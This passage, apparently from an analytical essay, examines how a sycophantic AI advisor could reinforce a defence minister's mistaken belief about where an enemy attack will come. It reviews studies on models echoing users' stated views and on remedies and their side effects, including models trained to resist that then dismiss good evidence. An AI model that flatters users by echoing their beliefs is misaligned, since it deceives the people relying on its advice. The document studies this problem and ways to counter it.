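Other work suggests that the more confident people already are, the less likely they are to accept an AI's answer that contradicts their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2026 paper, includes a small exploratory analysis of 27 people whose first answers differed from an AI's. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. At that rate, someone with an even chance of switching at a confidence of 2 would have about a 25 percent chance at a confidence of 4. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian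 airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

People may be especially reluctant to accept a warning about deception. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people's judgements differed more from an AI's as the AI became more confident that someone was being deceptive. In the low-accuracy condition, the gap averaged 39.5 points when the AI was very confident of deception and 22.6 points when it was very confident of honesty. An advisor that firmly told the minister a trusted agent was lying might meet similar resistance.

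But in all these cases the AI contradicted someone, and a leader can dismiss an AI's disagreement while still treating its agreement as confirmation. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw an AI's recommendation. The participants found the recommendation more trustworthy, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their own diagnosis.

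A leader who distrusts chatbots may still feel surer after one agrees with them. In one experiment on imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but an affirming reply raised their confidence that they were in the right by about as much as it did for the others.

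### How far a minister resembles these people

None of these participants was responsible for a country's defence. The closest were the cadets, who were in their early twenties and identifying aircraft for a trivial amount of course credit. A minister has more experience, more sources of information and far more to lose. Not all of these differences make a minister harder to mislead.

According to earlier research cited by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, people favour confirming information more strongly when they have already committed themselves to the belief, when the evidence is ambiguous, when the source seems credible, or when they want a particular conclusion to be true. A minister who has publicly sent brigades north on patchy intelligence meets the first two conditions and perhaps the fourth. Expertise isn't a reliable defence. The same paper describes a study of pathologists in which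 an AI that mirrored their own wrong estimates reinforced the errors, though time pressure unexpectedly weakened the effect.

Leaders have long practice with flattery. A minister who knows that aides earn approval by matching the minister's opinion, as in Prendergast's model, may have learned to discount their agreement. But the minister might still trust the same answer from an AI, which can't be promoted for agreeing. Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies had more effect on people who saw the source as objective, and many participants called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "fair".

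A staff can help by asking what the advisor's answer is based on, or by bringing a report that the advisor left out. It can also make matters worse. Suppose an aide consults the advisor, adopts its view and tells the minister that the attack will come in the north. The minister separately asks the advisor and gets the same answer. If the minister treats these as two independent opinions, each with a ratio of 4.5, the odds rise from 4 to 1 (80 percent) to 4 × 4.5 × 4.5 = 81 to 1 (nearly 99 percent), even though both opinions came from the same sycophantic model.

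*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) has some evidence that people respond to consensus among AIs. Participants made judgements with advice from panels of three or five AIs. When a panel was unanimous, their confidence rose, for example from 3.90 to 4.41 when they were judging incomes. When the panel was divided, it fell from 3.47 to 3.26. However, the study concerns agreement among the AIs, not agreement with the user.

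### Confidence or an end to the search

Raising the minister's confidence from 80 to 95 percent does not itself move any brigades, because they were already in the north. The extra confidence does harm later, when evidence of the southern attack arrives. The photograph of the bridging equipment, with its likelihood ratio of 1/4, would have lowered the minister's confidence from 80 percent to 50, but it lowers 95 percent only to 82. The minister is then still slightly surer of a northern attack than before consulting the advisor.

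The minister might also never see the photograph, because nobody may order the reconnaissance flight if the advisor's agreement seems to settle the question. That would help the enemy more than a rise in the minister's confidence, because an overconfident minister can still change their mind if enough evidence arrives.

The evidence that sycophantic AI leaves things out is stronger than the evidence that it makes people stop looking. Batista and Griffiths argue that the harm in their experiment came from the sequences people never saw. Their figures fit this. Confidence rose by only 5.4 points with the uninstructed AI but fell by 56.8 with random sequences, so most of the difference came from doubts that the random sequences raised and the AI did not. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a quarrel or consider that person's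 point of view.

It is less clear whether people stop looking of their own accord. In Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' experiment, participants took an average of 2.7 seconds to make their final choice after the AI agreed and 6.0 seconds after it disagreed. They apparently thought less when the AI agreed, but they had nothing further to look up, and keeping an answer is quicker than weighing a new one. Batista and Griffiths fixed the number of rounds at three, so their participants couldn't have searched for longer.

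Naveed and Fain let people talk for as long as they chose, up to seven exchanges. Discussions averaged 3.28 exchanges with the most agreeable version and 3.57 with the version that judged claims on their merits. That difference is small enough to be chance, so agreement did not noticeably shorten the conversation. But the minister needs to look for evidence outside the conversation, by sending out an aircraft, questioning the source or reading the reports that the advisor passed over. An experiment could let people buy more evidence after an AI had agreed with them, and count how many did. It would need to record this separately from confidence, because a minister whose confidence stays at 80 percent might still cancel the flight, as the enemy wanted.

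## Ways to keep the leader's belief from shaping the advice

The argument that deceiving the leader is enough fails if the advisor never learns of the leader's belief, if the advisor doesn't defer to it, or if the leader doesn't count the advisor's agreement as support. Keeping the belief from the advisor is the easiest option and probably the most effective, but the advisor also misses any good reasons the leader had for the belief.

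### Asking without the belief

Without help, the minister might write: "I expect the attack in the north. How many brigades will they send, and how should we reinforce?" The question assumes that the minister's belief is correct. A neutral version would be: "Using the attached reports, estimate the probability that the main attack in the next 30 days comes in the north, in the south, elsewhere, or not at all. List the reports for and against each." The north is now one of four options, and an aide can reorder them between runs in case the model favours whichever comes first.

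Phrasing a belief as a question makes a model less likely to affirm it. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested 40 debatable claims about health, relationships and hobbies, each worded in several ways, from a plain question to "I am convinced that...". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy when the user asked a question, more when the user made a statement, and the most when the user sounded convinced.

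The researchers then tested four ways to reduce sycophancy. Their estimates imply that telling a model to respond "without being sycophantic" cut the odds of a more sycophantic score by about 46 percent. Telling it to rewrite the statement as a question before answering cut them by 62 percent. Having another model do the rewriting, so that the answering model never saw the original, cut them by 81 percent. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" cut them by only about 21 percent, so an aide who writes "the minister expects" does little to keep the minister's belief from shaping the answer.

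Dubois and colleagues tested only single exchanges and did not check whether the answers stayed accurate. Their method of rewriting statements as questions would also turn the minister's remark into "Will the attack come in the north?", which still names the north, so an advisor that searches for documents might look up only reports about the north.

Removing the leader's belief from the prompt works better than asking the model to disregard it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models both sides of 60 disputes and changed only which side was the user's. On average, GPT-4.1's support for a position rose by 9.34 in log odds when the position was the user's, enough to raise a probability from 1 percent to 99 percent. Telling it to ignore which side was the user's, or to estimate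 what it would say if it didn't know, reduced the shift but left it large. In a parallel experiment on decisions such as loans and promotions, telling GPT-4.1 to answer as if it didn't know a person's race and gender backfired. Its answers ended up more than twice as far from the ones it gave when it really didn't know as they were without the instruction.

A fresh copy of the model can judge a question without knowing which side the user is on, unlike a person who has already been told. Christian and Mazor showed each model the verdict of such a copy. GPT-4.1 adopted the verdict 83 percent of the time when it favoured the user and 76 percent when it did not. The minister should therefore read the fresh copy's answer directly, not through an existing conversation with the model.

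The fresh conversation must also have memory turned off, because stored notes can put the belief back into the prompt. Ideally, an aide who doesn't know what the minister expects would choose the reports, much as doctors in a blinded drug trial don't know who received the drug. This may be hard to arrange when everyone in the ministry can see that the brigades are in the north. A file that lists the country's own deployments gives the advisor the same information.

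The main drawback is that the advisor loses the minister's knowledge. Where possible, staff should put the minister's briefings in the file and leave out only the minister's conclusion. If secrecy rules prevent that, the minister can combine the briefings with the advisor's answer afterwards, multiplying the odds based on the briefings by the likelihood ratio of the answer.

This calculation assumes that the briefings and the file are independent, so a minister who has already read the file will count some reports twice. It also can't show how the advisor would have used the missing information. If a secret source says that the bridging equipment in the south is there for an exercise, an advisor without that information may base its whole assessment on the photograph.

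### Training the advisor to agree less

Developers can try to make a model defer less even when it knows the user's belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a penalty during preference tuning, which subtracts something from the reward of any answer that endorses a false stance. The paper derives the smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing agreement:

penalty = (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections)

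If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the earlier example, β was 2 and the ratio of the weights was about 2.72, so the penalty is ½ × log(2.72) ≈ 0.5. This lowers the reward for agreeing from 1 to 0.5, the same as the reward for corrections, so the probability of agreement stays at 0.4 instead of rising to 0.64.

Agreement stays at 0.4. The minimal penalty preserves whatever agreement the model had before preference tuning, and Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in their models was already present before that stage. A larger penalty could lower agreement further but would change the model more.

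The penalty also needs a detector that recognises agreement, even when it consists only of selective emphasis. A model under training may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The paper calls its analysis of the penalty theoretical, but it cites a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy.

Yang and colleagues recommend starting earlier, by selecting and improving the data for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. They did not test this by retraining a model on selected data. Blank and colleagues tried to filter sycophancy out of preference data and failed, which suggests that this approach could be difficult.

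Adding training examples may be easier than finding the ones to remove. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning Google's PaLM models on artificial examples made them less sycophantic. This worked best after the researchers removed examples containing claims the model couldn't identify as true or false. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method that resembles the test for an echo. The developer records the model's response to a plain question, adds a statement that the user prefers a wrong answer, and trains the model to give its original response.

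These methods are better suited to facts than to forecasts. If the filter for unknown claims is important, the minister has a problem, because no model knows where next month's attack will come. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) reward each step of a model's reasoning that makes the correct answer more certain, which requires someone to know the correct answer. Developers could perhaps train a model on old forecasts whose outcomes are known, as long as the model hasn't already learned those outcomes.

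### What else the training removes

A model can become too resistant to its users. Beigi and colleagues write that earlier remedies often made models reject users' correct statements and stubbornly defend their own mistakes. Ma, Zou and colleagues measured this most directly in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026). They trained four small open models to keep correct answers when a user objected without evidence, then checked whether the models would still correct wrong answers when given a reference note with the relevant facts.

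The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. The first two result columns are for a version trained only to resist pressure, and the last two are for a version also trained to accept evidence.

| Type of question | Gives way to pressure (resistance only) | Accepts evidence (resistance only) | Gives way to pressure (both) | Accepts evidence (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
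| Little-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On fact-checking questions, training a model only to resist objections did more harm than good. The model gave way to baseless objections 32.9 points less often, but it also accepted good evidence 53.7 points less often. An advisor trained this way would be more likely to stand up to the minister, but also more likely to ignore the photograph of the bridging equipment.

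Training for both goals mostly avoided this in Llama-3.1, but across all four models and four kinds of question, it failed to improve both behaviours together in 7 of 16 cases. Qwen3-8B rarely gave way before it was trained to resist, and afterwards it gave way more often on every kind of question. A ministry that starts with a fairly independent model could therefore make it more likely to give way by training it to resist.

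Shapira and colleagues found a similar side effect in two open models. After they removed 1,000 weights (about one in ten million) that supported deference to users, the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. When they repeated the search using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same. The two behaviours seem to rely partly on the same weights, so it may be hard to remove one without weakening the other.

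In Xiao and Yu's search experiment, Claude Opus 5 resisted the user's mistakes and still learned from the documents. A ministry should test a model on both abilities before choosing it, because a low sycophancy score may only mean that the model rarely changes its mind.

### Telling the advisor to resist

Adding an instruction to a prompt is easy, but the results are unpredictable. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, it became biased against the user. The log odds of it supporting a position were 5.94 lower when the position was the user's. With such an instruction, the minister could lose the advisor's support for a correct belief by stating it.

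*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, points out that common measures score how much a model gives in to its user, with zero as the best result. Such measures cannot detect a model that has turned against its user's beliefs.

Shapira and colleagues also tried instructions that warned models only about deferring to the user. The models became less willing to accept answers from credible sources as well as from the user, and the two effects were closely correlated across the frontier models (0.87, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the source's was right, so some of this resistance kept models from correcting their mistakes.

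*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) presents a more promising instruction and a measure that can detect overcorrection. Bhalla and Gligorić ask the model a debate question twice, once with a remark that favours "yes" and once with a remark that favours "no". They divide the model's rate of saying yes in the first case by its rate in the second, and the score is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio. A score of 0 means the remark made no difference, 0.3 means the model said yes twice as often when the user favoured yes, and a negative score means it said yes less often when the user favoured yes.

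A plain instruction not to be sycophantic reduced the score for some models and raised it for Llama 4 Scout. The researchers then had models work through a series of steps before answering, including considering what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite. At the highest level of user confidence, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. A score of 1.40 means that it said yes 25 times as often when the user favoured yes as when the user favoured no, and 0.02 means about 1.05 times as often. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned against the user, moved further in that direction, to −0.37, or less than half as often.

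Bhalla and Gligorić found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence under these instructions. That is a good sign, but the check covered only one model answering yes-or-no debate questions, and a minister's file is far longer and more ambiguous.

### Counting only what survives both beliefs

The minister's staff can make the same comparison themselves by running the two conversations described earlier, where the minister expects the north in one and the south in the other. They should keep the advisor's answer only if it is the same both times.

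Suppose the advisor repeats whatever belief it hears in 60 percent of cases, and in the other 40 percent forms its own judgement, which is right three times in four. A minister who is 80 percent confident that an attack will come in the north mentions this belief, asks the advisor once, and is told "north". The advisor would give this answer 90 percent of the time if the attack were coming in the north (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75) and 70 percent of the time if it were coming in the south (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25). The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, so the answer should raise the minister's confidence only from 80 to 84 percent.

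With two conversations, the advisor says north both times with probability 0.3 if the attack is coming in the north and 0.1 if it isn't. The ratio is now 3, so when the advisor says north twice, the minister can raise the odds of a northern attack to 12 to 1, or 92 percent. If the advisor says south both times, the minister should drop to 57 percent. In the 60 percent of files where the answers differ, the minister learns nothing about the enemy but knows not to rely on the advisor.

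A truly neutral question would be better still, because in this example it would get the advisor's own judgement on every file. Reversing the belief is useful mainly when the staff can't be sure they have removed it. Even then, if the file, the deployments and last week's conversation all point to the north, one sentence about the south may not outweigh them, and the advisor could answer "north" both times while still repeating the ministry's belief.

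### Asking several models

Agreement among several advisors is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose three models have not heard the minister's belief and each is right three times in four. If their errors are independent, a unanimous "north" has a likelihood ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and raises the minister's confidence from 80 percent to over 99. If they always make the same errors, the ratio is only 3, the same as for one model.

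Asking three models loses most of its benefit if they share even some of their errors. If the three all make the same judgement on half of the files and judge independently on the other half, the likelihood ratio of a unanimous answer is about 4.4. That is much closer to the 3 for a single model than to the 27 for three independent ones, and the minister should be about 95 percent sure.

The models' agreement is even weaker evidence if they have been told the leader's belief. In Allen and Peterson's experiment, leading models from four companies all moved towards finding no effect when the user wanted that result, so buying from different companies would not have protected that user.

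Srivatsan proposes running independent systems with different starting assumptions and having a person step in when they disagree. He warns that agreement between systems trained on the same doctrine is not independent confirmation. Disagreement is probably more useful, since it shows the minister that the file supports more than one reading. The proposal doesn't protect against a mistake that all the systems make.

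### Appointing someone to disagree

A ministry can also question the belief itself, which the deceiver needs the minister to keep. The CIA's 1980 paper on deception maxims advised potential victims to examine their own assumptions. Few people do this well alone, so organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured view, whatever they privately think.

Experiments give moderate support to using a devil's advocate. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate had criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the expert's advice alone. But sincere dissent seems to work better. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who sincerely disagreed with a group to people playing three versions of the devil's advocate role. The sincere dissenters led others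 to produce more and better solutions. A companion study found signs that a devil's advocate can prompt people to think of further arguments for their original view.

Srivatsan wants armed forces to regularly use a "Dissent Mode" in which the AI argues against the commander's preferred plan. An advisor in this mode would argue for the south whether or not the attack was coming there, so its dissent alone has a likelihood ratio of 1. Its argument is valuable only if it brings up reports that the minister had missed or explained away. The minister also knows that somebody ordered the dissent, which makes it easy to dismiss.

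An advisor that says south without having heard the minister's belief is closer to a sincere dissenter, because it could have agreed. If the findings about people carry over to AI, which nobody seems to have tested, the minister would do better to get an answer before sharing the belief and ask for the strongest case against it afterwards.

Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, retired officers at the US Army's staff college, make a broader proposal in *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). They want an AI "Chief Skeptic" that refuses vague assurances, demands numerical probabilities and makes leaders consider rival explanations. The method for considering rival explanations comes from Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists several explanations and judges how well each report fits each one.

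The method would suit the minister's case. A report of tanks near the northern border fits an attack in the north, but it fits almost as well with an attack in the south and a decoy in the north. Listing both explanations shows that the report is much weaker evidence of a northern attack than it first seemed.

The Small Wars Journal article reports no test of the Chief Skeptic and calls it "incorruptible" without explaining how a model would become so. Asking for numerical probabilities would not be enough, because the models in Atwell and colleagues' experiments gave them and users' opinions still shifted the estimates.

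Kwik argues that armed forces need to train users as well as improve the models, because design alone can never fully remove sycophancy. Training could at least teach staff to ask neutral questions. It is less likely to teach them when to distrust an agreeable answer, since even the ideal reasoners in Chandra and colleagues' simulations sometimes failed at that.

### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

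The minister can also commit to a response before the evidence arrives. The ministry might write down today that two brigades will move south if a photograph shows bridging equipment near the southern border. The rule reflects how much weight the minister would give that photograph today. Without the rule, the advisor might make the minister more confident that an attack will come from the north, and the minister might then see the same photograph and leave the brigades where they are.

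Srivatsan recommends that commanders state before an operation which observable conditions would invalidate the plan's main assumptions. A "Red Cell Officer", with authority to bypass the normal chain of command, would certify that the commanders had considered the dissenting analysis. He offers no evidence that this works, and asks for a six-month pilot of a related procedure in one joint command.

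The main advantage of such a rule is that it doesn't depend on the advisor. But somebody has to look for the bridging equipment, so the ministry should also schedule the reconnaissance flights in advance, before an agreeable answer can make them seem unnecessary. The rule also has to stay secret, because an enemy who learned that bridging equipment would trigger the move could hide the equipment, or display it in the south when planning to attack in the north.

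### Planted evidence

None of these remedies fixes the advice when planted evidence has misled the advisor. With dummy tanks and a double agent's report in the file, the advisor in the earlier example gave the north a probability of 86 percent without hearing the minister's opinion. A neutral question will get the same answer. The advisor will say north in both of the reversed conversations, and other models that read the same file will probably agree.

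The checks can even make the deception more effective. A minister who tests whether the advisor is repeating the minister's own belief, and finds no sign of it, has good reason to treat the answer as independent. The minister's confidence in the belief may then rise from 80 percent to 92. Without the test, a prudent minister might have discounted the answer.

Training a model to give every claim less weight would make it harder to mislead, but also less likely to believe a true warning. Listing a decoy among the possible explanations reminds the minister that the tanks may be dummies, but doesn't show whether they are. To find out, somebody has to look more closely at the tanks or discover who controls the agent.
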